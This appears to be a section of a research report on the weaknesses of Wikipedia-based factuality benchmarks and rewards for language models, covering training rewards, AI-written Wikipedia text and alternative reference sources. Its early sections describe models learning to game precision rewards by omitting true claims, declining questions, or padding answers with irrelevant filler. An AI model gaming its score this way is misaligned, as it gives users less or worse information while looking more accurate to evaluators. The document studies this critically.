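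This reward can teach a model to leave out claims it is sure of and include ones it is less sure of. Adding a claim to a biography raises the expected score only if Wikipedia is more likely to support it than the average claim already there. Suppose eight of the ten claims in a biography of Brankaert are supported. The model is 95% sure that she has two daughters, but Wikipedia includes this detail for only 20% of people. The chance that her article supports the claim is then about 19%, and adding it lowers the expected score from 80% to about 74%. The model is only 85% sure that she studied in Ghent, but Wikipedia almost always gives a person's university, so the chance of support is about 83% and adding the claim raises the expected score slightly.

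Tian and colleagues' own results are partly reassuring. Their model made more statements that Wikipedia supported and fewer that it did not. They also trained a version without Wikipedia, using the model's confidence as the reward. They measured confidence by asking the model the same question 20 times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. This version did not improve on both counts together. But the test used the same scoring method as the Wikipedia reward, so the version trained with that reward had an advantage.

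#### Shorter biographies

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) has clearer evidence that models learn to say less. The researchers had small models write biographies of several thousand people, removed some of the claims, and trained the models on what was left. If nothing was left, they substituted a refusal. In one version they kept only claims that the person's Wikipedia article supported. In another they chose the claims with a probe, a simple program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is supported. They then tested the models on 932 other people. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The last column is the product of the first two and is approximate.

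| Training text | Supported, % | Claims per biography | Refused, % | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 | 19 |
| Facts from the opening of the Wikipedia article | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 | 6 |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 | 7 |
| Model's own claims, chosen by Wikipedia support | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 | 8 |
| Model's own claims, chosen by the probe | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 | 8 |

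Choosing claims by Wikipedia support more than doubled the score, but the number of supported claims per biography fell by more than half. Some of this happened because the researchers limited the training texts to the same number of claims for every method, to make the comparison fair. Even random selection raised the score by 24 points, more than half of the 40-point gain from selecting by Wikipedia support. But random selection still taught the model something about its own knowledge, because the limit was lower for people about whom the model had made few supported claims.

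The probe did best, and the researchers see it as a measure of what the model itself believes. But they trained the probe on labels from Wikipedia articles about 250 other people. If those articles left out a true fact, the probe learned to classify it as unsupported.

The researchers acknowledge that a model can make correct claims about a person that the person's Wikipedia page doesn't support. They also warn that a model that knows less about people of a certain gender or race might learn to refuse to write about them more often. Even if the model knows as much about one group as another, a reward based on Wikipedia could teach it to say less about the group whose articles omit more true facts.

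None of this proves that the claims the models dropped were true but missing from Wikipedia. To test that, researchers would have to collect the claims a model made before training but not afterwards, and check them against other sources. The comparison by Amatya and colleagues comes close to this test for FLAME, a method that rewards the share of supported claims. FLAME's biographies contained about 12% fewer claims with support on the web than the model's biographies before this training, and their precision was no higher.

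#### Declining to answer

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied a Wikipedia-based reward to models that reason step by step before answering. The reward has three parts. A response gets 1 point for the right format and loses 1 for the wrong one. A correct final answer earns 2 points, declining to answer earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 1. The response also earns up to 1 point based on the share of facts in its reasoning that a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia supports.

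They tested a small DeepSeek model on 300 questions from SimpleQA.

| Reward used in training | Wrong, % | Declined, % | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0 | 20.3 | 1.7 |
| Format only | 74.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Format and Wikipedia support | 80.7 | 17.3 | 2.0 |
| Format and final answer | 60.7 | 37.3 | 2.0 |
| All three | 57.7 | 40.7 | 1.7 |

With all three parts, wrong answers fell by 20 percentage points and refusals rose by 20, while the model answered five questions correctly both before and after training. The reward for declining probably caused most of the change. If a model has a chance q of being right, an attempt earns 3q − 1 points on average, so declining, which earns one point, is better unless q is above two thirds. When Ren and colleagues replaced that point with a penalty, the trained model gave wrong answers 78.7% of the time, about as often as the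 original model.

Wrong answers rose by nearly seven points when the Wikipedia reward was added to the format reward, though with 300 questions some of that rise could be chance. A larger DeepSeek model gained more from the full reward, with correct answers rising from about 3.7% to 5.3% and refusals doubling.

For someone asking about a real person, "I don't know" is usually better than a false answer, so this training can be useful even if the model learns no new facts. But if the score ignores refusals, the training can appear to have increased the model's knowledge. Amatya and colleagues found that the released version of KnowRL declined most SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7, which they attribute to the exclusion of refusals from the score.

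#### Rewarding completeness

A reward can also discourage omissions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines precision with recall, the share of facts on a prepared checklist that the answer includes, so a three-word biography would score badly. But if the checklist came from Wikipedia, mentioning Brankaert's daughters would still not increase the reward.

FactGRPO, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues tested, sets the reward by dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. Eight supported claims out of ten earn 0.73, and 16 out of 20 earn 0.76, so a longer answer earns more at the same precision. However, true but irrelevant filler, like the remarks about what garden designers do, also raised the reward. FactGRPO may not have caused the filler, though, since about two fifths of the long answers from the other models contained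 it too.

### Tests that avoid overlap

New questions, like those of Bang and colleagues, prevent a model from memorizing a test, but the answers still come from articles it was probably trained on. Avoiding overlap altogether requires different subjects, facts or training data.

Bang and colleagues also ask about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse or an animal whose name combines parts of real animals' names. No training text can describe them, so any detail a model gives is made up. Testers could do the same with invented people like Odile Brankaert. This tests whether a model will answer "I don't know," but not how accurate its answers about real people are.

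Another option is to choose real people whose Wikipedia articles appeared after a model's training data ended. For instance, a model trained on text up to September 2018 could have learned about Donna Strickland from physics journals and university websites, but not from a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia records when each article appeared, so such people are easy to find. Nobody seems to have published a biography test built this way. The test would need to match these people carefully with people who have older articles, because people with new articles are often younger or less well known, and models would probably do worse on them anyway. It would also need to leave out events after the training data ended.

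Testers could also compare a model's accuracy on facts in people's Wikipedia articles with its accuracy on facts about the same people found only elsewhere, such as in a regional newspaper. If the model did much better on the Wikipedia facts, its score on them would overstate its accuracy on other facts about those people. The two sets of facts would have to be about equally well known, because Wikipedia tends to include facts that many other sources repeat.

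The most direct approach is to train a model without Wikipedia. *It's All Training* compares two models that differed only in their data. One trained on about 17 passes through the English Wikipedia, and the other on educational PDF documents. After some extra training in answering questions, the Wikipedia model scored 10.2% on a set of general, open-ended tests and the PDF model scored 13.5%. Both models were too small to do well. The main comparison on Wikipedia subjects, where overlap should matter most, includes neither model.

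Removing every trace of a subject from training data is also difficult. The SYNTH developers chose 600 new subjects from outside their training articles, but 298 of the titles still appeared in the training text. Many of these matches were harmless because the title was a common phrase or part of another name. Ordinary web data would be much harder to clean, because other websites copy and paraphrase Wikipedia.

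If researchers did train two otherwise identical models, one with Wikipedia and one without, they could have both write biographies of the same people and check every claim against Wikipedia and against independent sources. That would give p, c and e for each model. The formula for comparing two groups of people, with a term added for the difference in e, would then give the effect of overlap on the score. Writing Δ for the difference between the two models,

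$$\Delta S = \Delta p\,(\bar{c} - \bar{e}) + \bar{p}\,\Delta c + (1-\bar{p})\,\Delta e$$

The added third term comes from the model sharing Wikipedia's mistakes. If training on Wikipedia raises p from 75% to 80%, c from 60% to 85% and e from 2% to 10%, the score rises from 45.5% to 70%. Of that 24.5-point increase, 19.4 points come from claim coverage, 1.8 from shared mistakes, and only 3.3 from the model being right more often.

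## AI-written text in Wikipedia

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have used language models to write parts of Wikipedia. A tester may therefore be checking one model's claims against text that another model wrote. If that text contains an invented detail, a later model that repeats it can be marked correct.

### How an invented detail becomes a correct answer

Suppose an editor asks a chatbot in 2025 to expand the short article on Odile Brankaert, the invented Belgian hydrologist. The chatbot falsely writes that she won a national prize for flood research in 1994 and cites a real book about Belgian rivers. The editor pastes the paragraph into the article, and nobody checks the book. A developer then trains a model on a new snapshot of Wikipedia that includes the prize. When a tester asks that model about Brankaert in 2027, its answer includes the prize, and the checker labels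 the claim "supported".

| Step | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The chatbot produces a false but plausible detail | The detail happens to be true |
| Pasting | The editor adds it without checking | The editor reads the cited book |
| Survival | The detail stays until someone copies the site | Other editors cut the sentence or delete the article |
| Snapshot | The tester uses a copy that contains it | The tester uses an older copy |
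| Repetition | The later model makes the same claim | The model never learned it, or leaves it out |
| Checking | The checker reads only the article | The checker also reads the cited book |

When an invented claim is pasted into Wikipedia but never earns a later model a point, the usual reason is probably that editors removed it or that the model didn't repeat it. Editors remove a lot of AI-written text, and models fail to recall much of their training text. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, even GPT-4o could answer only about half of the questions drawn from Wikipedia articles. If a fifth of the pasted inventions survived and a later model repeated one in twenty of those, only one in 100 would earn a point.

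A later model can also match an AI-written detail without having learned it from Wikipedia in training, though. A chatbot that searches the web can read the detail in the article. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), a report on a panel discussion held by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, says that chatbots pick up new edits so quickly that even obscure articles have become targets for manipulation. The later model may also make the same guess as the earlier one without having seen the article. For example, if the earlier model guessed which prize a Belgian hydrologist won and that guess is now in the article, a later model that guesses the same prize will be marked correct.

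AI-written text can also enter Wikipedia without a human adding it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an AI agent that added articles until editors banned it.

### How much AI-written text there is

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They first set each detector to flag about 1% of a sample of articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with language models. GPTZero then flagged 156 of the new articles (5.4%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%).

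Both detectors flagged the same 45 new articles, whereas chance would have produced about five matches. Among the older articles, the detectors had no false alarms in common. This is good evidence that most of the 45 were AI-written.

Brooks and colleagues subtracted the 1% of false alarms from GPTZero's 5.36% and reported 4.36% as a lower bound. It is a lower bound because a detector also misses some AI-written text. If a detector flags a share F of all articles, catches a share d of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share b of the others, the true share of AI-written articles is

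$$a = \frac{F - b}{d - b}$$

If GPTZero detected 70% of the AI-written articles, for example, the true share would be 6.3%. Brooks and colleagues had no sample of articles known to be AI-written, so they didn't estimate the detection rate, d.

Later figures are higher, but they can't be compared directly with the 5% from 2024 because they come from a different detector and include drafts. Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer who co-founded Wikipedia's AI clean-up project, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that the newer detector, Pangram, had flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) relays the interview, in which Lebleu called the numbers a "very conservative lower bound". The decline in 2026 may mean that people used AI less or that they became better at disguising it.

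Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%) of the 3,078 new articles that participants in the organization's programs had created since 2022. None of the flagged articles were from before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that false alarms are rare. But according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the organization can't tell how much AI-written text Pangram misses. In Wiki Education's student program, the flagged share peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10% after staff began to warn students whose text Pangram had flagged. These students had training and supervision, so they aren't typical of new editors.

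#### From new pages to all biographies

No study seems to have measured how much of the text in Wikipedia's biographies is AI-written. Figures for new pages are a poor substitute because many drafts never become articles, editors delete some of the articles that do appear, and the figures cover all subjects, not just people.

Above all, new articles are few compared with old ones. The English edition gained about 79,000 biographies between December 2024 and March 2026, when it had 2.12 million. If a fifth of the added biographies were AI-written, they would make up less than 1% of the total. If biographies had grown at the same rate since ChatGPT's release, and a fifth of the additions had been AI-written throughout, the share would be about 2%. (This leaves out AI-written passages in older articles, which could raise the number considerably.)

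*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such passages by tracking word frequencies instead of using a detector. Language models overuse certain words, such as "crucial" and "additionally". The researchers had GPT-4o-mini revise a set of Wikipedia articles and recorded how much each word's frequency changed. They then looked for the same changes in yearly copies of articles from eight subject categories, after allowing for trends that had begun before ChatGPT. They estimated that the influence of language models was about 1% in some categories by January 2025. The estimate varied with the choice of words, and none of the categories consisted of biographies.

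The web as a whole contains much more AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate uses two detectors and a more elaborate version of the correction above, with error rates that vary by language, type of site and length of text. For the most central websites, the estimated share was 11.6%. This group includes Wikimedia's sites but also platforms such as WordPress.org and Wix, so the figure isn't an estimate for Wikipedia.

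A biography test could still contain a higher share of AI-written articles than Wikipedia as a whole. Most famous people had articles long before 2022, so newer articles are mostly about lesser-known people. Tests that follow Min and colleagues deliberately include many such people. New articles will be most common in tests that use a recent copy of Wikipedia and select obscure people.

### What is wrong with the text

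About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in 2025 reviewing the 178 flagged articles. Only 7% of the articles cited sources that didn't exist, which was the problem the staff had expected. More than two thirds contained plausible sentences that cited a real and relevant source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation had this problem.

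A bad citation doesn't prove that a sentence is false. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest suitable sources, but linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Human editors make the same mistake. Walden and colleagues found no support in the accessible sources for about a quarter of the footnoted claims in Wikipedia biographies. Wiki Education reviewed only flagged articles, so it has no failure rate for its other students' work. AI-written text is very probably worse, given the wide gap between "a quarter" and "nearly every", but nobody has measured how many of the unsupported sentences are untrue.

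A wrong citation doesn't affect a checker that reads only the article's text. If the article correctly states that Brankaert studied in Ghent but cites the wrong book, it is still a good answer key on that point. The false-credit rate, e, rises only if the statement is false and the tested model makes the same claim.

Some AI-written passages cite real sources that have nothing to do with the subject. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, reports that volunteers found such passages in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passages cited a German and a French publication, both off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

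Brooks and colleagues read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged, along with their edit histories. Eight promoted a business, website or other organization. One of these described an English-style country estate in the United Kingdom and claimed that notable people had lived there. The moderator who deleted it found that nearly all the links were dead, that one was labeled "fictional", and that the house was for sale. Another eight pushed a political view. One user created five of them, all about Albanian history, and had also changed the outcome of a conflict in an existing article from "Mixed Results" to "Victory". The user's new pages included a biography of the military leader Elez Isufi. Wikipedia later removed the flagged pages and banned the user for operating several accounts.

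Other flagged articles were well organized and had good citations. Brooks and colleagues think the people who created these articles knew the subject and used a model as a writing aid. On average, though, the English articles flagged by either detector had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for all new articles. The flagged articles also had less than a quarter as many links to other pages, relative to their length.

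### Wikipedia's rules on AI

In 2023 volunteers on the English edition founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find AI-written text and repair or remove it. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* reports that the project began after a few editors noticed unnatural writing with clear signs of AI. Editors can also mark a suspicious page with a warning banner. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) studied the reasons editors give for adding these banners and describes those reasons as a record of what editors have learned to look for. A page without a banner may therefore contain AI-written text of a kind editors don't yet recognize.

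The formal rules came later and became stricter in steps.

| Date | Rule on the English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators may quickly delete pages with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing |
| 24 November 2025 | Editors should not use language models to create new articles from scratch |
| 20 March 2026 | Editors may not use language models to write or rewrite article content, with two exceptions |

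The speedy deletion rule let administrators skip the usual week of discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that people can produce bogus articles quickly, so editors need an equally quick way to delete them. Typical signs that an article qualifies include a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", but a high score from an AI detector is not enough.

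Willison (2025) quotes the November guideline, which applied only to entirely new articles, so an editor could still have a chatbot add a paragraph about Brankaert's prize to her existing article. The March 2026 guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, extended the restriction to existing articles, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. Because some people naturally write like a language model, the guideline requires more evidence than writing style before editors punish someone.

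News reports describe the vote differently. Futurism's *Wikipedia Editors Tried and Tried to Work With AI Content* gives the result as 40 to 2, while Adair's (2026) *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* mentions overwhelming support in a discussion with more than 40 participants. Wikipedia's guideline page gives no count. The exact tally has no formal importance because editors settle such questions by weighing arguments until they reach a consensus.

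A ban doesn't remove existing text, and enforcement depends on someone noticing violations. When Wiki Education proposed deleting several of its participants' AI-written articles because the content was fully invented, other editors objected and removed the proposals. Since 24 September 2026, software on the English edition has warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The other editions added the warning on 8 October. Anyone who strips out that data or retypes the text avoids the warning.

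Other editions have their own rules. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the German edition has considered a complete ban, and describes how a language-model tool called WikiVault changed the work of the Korean edition. In a forum post, *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience writes that the English and German editions now both have "extreme AI-purity policies", and complains of being falsely accused of using AI. One aggrieved editor's post is weak evidence about the German rules, but a tester who uses several editions still can't assume that the English ban applies to all of them.

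### Translation and small editions

AI translation can add errors that weren't in the original article. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles and uses language models for most of the work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors found errors in some of these translations. In a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family, Lebleu found a problem with the passage on the family's origin by looking up the book page it cited. Other translations swapped sources, added unsourced sentences, or included paragraphs based on unrelated material.

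These translations were into English, where many editors could check them. The English edition requires translators to know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate. Small editions have far fewer people to check translations, and some already consist largely of automatic text. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in Egyptian Arabic. These numbers don't measure text by language models, because much of the text came from older programs that fill in templates or translate word by word. Those programs make mistakes, but they don't add invented details, such as a prize, to a biography.

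AI-written text is also harder to find in languages other than English. Brooks and colleagues got lower percentages for new German, French and Italian articles than for English ones, but their detectors were designed mainly for English. When Visokay and colleagues tested Binoculars on texts in several languages, it caught only 15.1% of the AI-written ones that weren't in English. If such a detector flagged 3% of an edition's new articles and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones, the true share of AI-written articles would be about 14%. Detectors can also react to translation itself. Binoculars flagged 57 Italian articles that one contributor had translated from French.

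Translation weakens one remedy for gaps in the English edition, which is to check claims against several editions. If someone uses a chatbot to translate Brankaert's English article into Dutch, the false prize will be in both. A tester may take the Dutch article as confirmation, although it adds no independent evidence.

### What testers can do

The simplest defence is to use a snapshot from before ChatGPT's release. This breaks the loop because the checker finds no prize in Brankaert's article and marks the claim "not supported", even if the model learned about the prize from a later copy. Min and colleagues used a snapshot from 1 April 2023, only four months after the release, so it probably contains very little AI-written text. However, old snapshots lack recent facts and people.

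A tester who needs a current article can use tools such as WikiBlame to search its edit history and find when a given sentence was added. Sentences added before December 2022 are almost certainly free of chatbot text. The tester can accept those that remain in the current article and treat newer ones with more caution. Using the current article also avoids errors that editors have since removed.

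Another option is to run a detector on the articles and drop those it flags. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 biographies are AI-written, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 26 biographies, of which 10 are by humans. These flags are too unreliable for accusing editors, but they work well for cleaning a test, because dropping the flagged articles removes only ten good ones and cuts the number of AI-written ones from 20 to four. Real articles are harder to classify because people mix their own sentences with a model's, so *TSM-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on text from realistic Wikipedia editing tasks.

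Only checking the citations finds claims that their sources don't support, whether a person or an AI wrote them. This is slow, as Wiki Education's month of work shows, and it isn't possible when the source is a book the tester can't get. Lebleu mentions another volunteer's AI program that compares claims with their sources, but it also makes mistakes.

| Defence | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
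| Snapshot from before ChatGPT | Errors by people and older programs | No recent facts or people |
| Dates from the edit history | False sentences added before December 2022 | Newer sentences still need checking |
| Detector | Disguised, edited or translated AI text | Loses some articles by humans |
| Checking citations | Sentences whose sources are out of reach | Many hours of work |

The edit history and the citations work best together, because the history shows which citations to check. If 500 of a test's 10,000 supported claims rely on sentences added since ChatGPT's release, the tester needs to check the sources of only those 500 and can accept the rest as before. The tester should label a claim "unverifiable" if the cited source doesn't support it, because the claim may still be true.

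### The effect on scores

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI-written text in Wikipedia has changed any model's factuality score. The nearest evidence is a simulation by Huang and colleagues, which used a translation test made up of Wikipedia sentences and their human translations. A system scores higher on this test the more closely its wording matches the human translation. For the simulation, the researchers replaced the human translations with ones by GPT-4o-mini.

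| Score for translation into French | Human reference | GPT-4o-mini reference |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's NLLB | 87.04 | 96.75 |
| Helsinki-NLP | 88.39 | 89.40 |

When the researchers replaced every reference translation with one written by a language model, most scores rose, and in French the two systems swapped ranks. So a reference written by a language model can favour some systems over others. But AI-written text probably makes up a few percent of Wikipedia at most. The translation score also depends on wording, whereas a biography test compares facts, so a model that gives a different date from the article gains nothing by using similar wording.

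The average effect on biography tests is probably still small, judging by the formula for errors in an answer key, w(m − t). Suppose that 2% of a test's articles are AI-written and that these are wrong on 30% of the points a model covers. Then w, the share of claims that concern wrong points, is 0.6%, and a model that repeats half of these errors (m) and corrects a tenth (t) would gain 0.24 percentage points. If the test used only people with new articles, and a fifth of those articles were AI-written, the gain would be 2.4 percentage points. The 30% is a guess, and half is probably too high a value of m for a model without web search.

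Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements. They could collect AI-written sentences about people that have been in Wikipedia for at least a year and use independent sources to establish which are false. They could then score model-written biographies against the articles with and without the false sentences, as in the experiment proposed for Wikipedia's other errors. The models should include some whose training ended before the sentences appeared. If those models, with web search off, made the same false claims as often as newer ones did, they would be producing the claims without having seen the sentences, and removing Wikipedia from the training data wouldn't prevent that.

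## Checking against other sources

A tester has to look beyond Wikipedia to confirm some claims about a person. For example, a local newspaper may mention Odile Brankaert's two daughters, and the university in Leuven may list her former posts on its website. Each alternative reduces some of the problems with using Wikipedia but adds others.

| Reference | Faults of Wikipedia it reduces | Faults it adds |
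|---|---|---|
| Open web search | Missing people and details, outdated facts | Unreliable pages, confusion between namesakes |
| Approved websites | Missing people | Good pages outside the list don't count |
| AI-written encyclopedia | Possibly some missing details | Invented details, merged people |
| Structured database | Vague wording | Few kinds of facts |
| Professional register | Doubt about qualifications | Nothing beyond the profession |
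| National biographical dictionary | Text without expert review | Often no living people |
| The subject or an expert | Unpublished facts, errors in print | Bias, faulty memory, small samples |

### Open web search

SAFE, a program from 2024, applies FActScore's method using the web instead of Wikipedia. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, searches the web for each one, and judges it from the results.

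Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that SAFE splits everything into claims, including opinions and trivia. SAFE turned one passage about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place". Their program, VeriScore, extracts only claims that someone could verify. It searches Google for each claim and gives a language model the titles, links and short excerpts of up to ten results. It doesn't open the pages, so it can miss a fact that appears further down a page.

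VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure, with GPT-5 doing the checking. Newer programs mostly change how they search. *DeepFact* (2026) explains that FIRE either gives a verdict or writes another query, and repeats this until it is confident. *VeriFastScore* (2025) gathers the evidence first, then extracts and checks all the claims together. *SAGE* (2026) uses an agent that summarizes what it finds and refines its next search.

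A web search can find evidence about people who have no Wikipedia article, and about details that an article leaves out. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, it supported more than twice as many of a model's claims as Wikipedia did. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and reported very little effect, because the numbers of supported and unsupported claims correlated at 0.93 and 0.82 with the originals. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier comparison, because a correlation doesn't show whether Wikipedia supported fewer claims than Google. If Wikipedia had supported exactly half as many claims as Google in every answer, the correlation for supported claims would still have been 1.

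Web searches also leave many claims unsettled. Song, Kim and Iyyer had people check 320 claims from biographies and other kinds of answers against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore groups contradicted claims with inconclusive ones, as FActScore does. When the researchers read 40 claims that VeriScore had rejected, they found no direct evidence against the claims and often couldn't tell whether the model had invented them.

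#### When the checker is too lenient

A checker can also accept claims that the evidence doesn't support. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using answers whose claims people had already labeled. Their own program, also called EAVer, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds.

| Program | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted, % |
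|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1 |

The answers covered many subjects besides people, and the percentages count only claims that a program could match to the human-labeled ones. Even so, the error rates are high, and more searching didn't guarantee stricter checking. Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, wrongly accepted fewer claims than three of the programs did using Google.

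A lenient checker can produce a nearly correct score by accident. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 claims are true, and that the web supports 60 of the true claims and three of the 20 false ones. A checker that accepted only the supported claims would give a score of 63%. One that also accepted 36% of the other 37 claims would give about 76%, close to the true 80%, because the claims it wrongly accepted would partly offset the true claims that the web doesn't support.

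A lenient checker also makes models look more alike. A second model has only 50 true claims, and the web supports the same shares of its true and false claims as before. The perfect checker would give it 45% and the lenient one about 65%. The two models differ in accuracy by 30 points, but the lenient checker shows a gap of less than 12 points.

#### Faults that the web shares with Wikipedia

A web search isn't a fully independent check on Wikipedia. Other websites copy its articles, and journalists repeat claims from them, as they did with a false claim about who invented the toaster. A tester who excludes wikipedia.org from the results can still end up comparing Wikipedia's claims with copies of them.

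People whom newspapers and publishers have neglected are also hard to find on the web, especially if they share a name with someone better known. A search for the dentist Odile Brankaert may return mostly pages about the hydrologist of the same name, and a short excerpt may not show which of them it is about.

AI-written text is probably more common on the rest of the web than in Wikipedia, and most websites have no volunteers looking for it. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer with a web search can therefore find it supported by a claim that another chatbot made up.

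### A list of approved sites

A tester can keep out the worst pages by restricting the search to reputable websites. Saeed and Razniewski did this in a second check of the encyclopedia that gpt-5-mini wrote from memory. They scored 133 websites for quality out of 100, giving *Britannica* 100, Reuters 94 and Biography.com 75. They blocked Wikipedia, Wikidata, social media and online shops. For each subject, the program searched for the name and read up to three of the best pages.

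| Subjects from the random sample | Number | With usable evidence | Supported, % | Refuted, % | Unverifiable, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Wikipedia, checked against Wikipedia | 567 | 567 | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| Not in Wikipedia, checked against the web | 433 | 311 | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |
| All, checked against the web | 1,000 | 779 | 56.5 | 0.7 | 42.8 |

With both references, 88% of the subjects could be checked, up from 57% with Wikipedia alone. But 122 of the 433 subjects outside Wikipedia had no usable evidence, and the support percentages leave them out. Counting all claims about them as unsupported would lower the 57.6% to about 41%.

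The approved sites were also a weaker reference than Wikipedia for subjects that Wikipedia covers. The last two rows of the table imply that the web supported about 56% of the claims about the 468 such subjects with web evidence. Wikipedia supported 68% of the claims about a slightly larger group. One reason may be that the program searched only for the subject's name. A page about Brankaert's daughters might not be among the top three results for "Odile Brankaert", although a search for the claim itself would find it.

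The program can also read sites that are not on the approved list. An unlisted site whose address ends in .org, .edu or .gov gets a score of 70, and the program reads any page with a score of at least 60. It could therefore read a copy of Wikipedia on an unlisted .org site. One of the 133 approved sites, New World Encyclopedia, bases many of its articles on Wikipedia's.

The list is also too strict in places. Other unlisted sites score 35, so the program would not read Brankaert's staff page on a Belgian university's .be site. All the universities on the list are American or European, and so are all the news organizations except Al Jazeera. The approved sites may therefore have less information about people from Africa, Asia and Latin America, whom Wikipedia also covers thinly.

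### An encyclopedia written by AI

Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, could in principle cover people whom no volunteer has written about. To test its reliability, Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 subjects from among Wikipedia's most-edited articles and compared Grokipedia's articles on them with ones that gpt-5-mini wrote from memory for LLMpedia. They checked up to ten claims from each article.

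| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia, % | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| Refuted by Wikipedia, % | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Supported by web sources, % | 76.3 | 73.4 |
| Refuted by web sources, % | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Similarity of wording to Wikipedia, from 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Average length, words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

The 79.1% doesn't measure Grokipedia's accuracy. Its articles are more than three times as long as LLMpedia's, so the ten claims may include more details that Wikipedia lacks. A claim that corrected an error in Wikipedia would also count against Grokipedia. The refuted shares are better evidence against Grokipedia, because its share was more than twice LLMpedia's under both references.

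Grokipedia doesn't publish its method, but Saeed and Razniewski found one article that still contained the program's exchanges with its search tools. They also found an article that combined a politician with a basketball player, and another that merged three people into one.

These faults make Grokipedia a poor answer key. Its wording is about twice as close to Wikipedia's as LLMpedia's is, which suggests that it draws heavily on Wikipedia and probably inherits some of its gaps and mistakes. A claim that appears in both Grokipedia and Wikipedia may therefore be only one piece of evidence. A tester who used Grokipedia to grade xAI's own models might also mark a model correct for repeating a guess that an earlier version had put into the article.

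Most of the 1,000 subjects are probably also much better documented than an obscure hydrologist. Less material exists about obscure people, so Grokipedia's articles about them could well be worse. A tester can still use such an article to find sources, as long as they judge whether a claim is true from the sources themselves.

### Databases, registers and biographical dictionaries

A checker using a structured database such as Wikidata doesn't have to interpret prose, but can't confirm or refute most of what a biography contains. For example, the database has no standard entry for "helped reform flood planning in Flanders".

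*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing the facts before asking the question. Its program picks a random subject from a knowledge graph, a database that records facts as links between entries. It then asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular details. For Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. The checker awards one point for each detail that matches the database. It doesn't check the rest of the overview at this stage, so a model could invent an award for Williams without losing a point.

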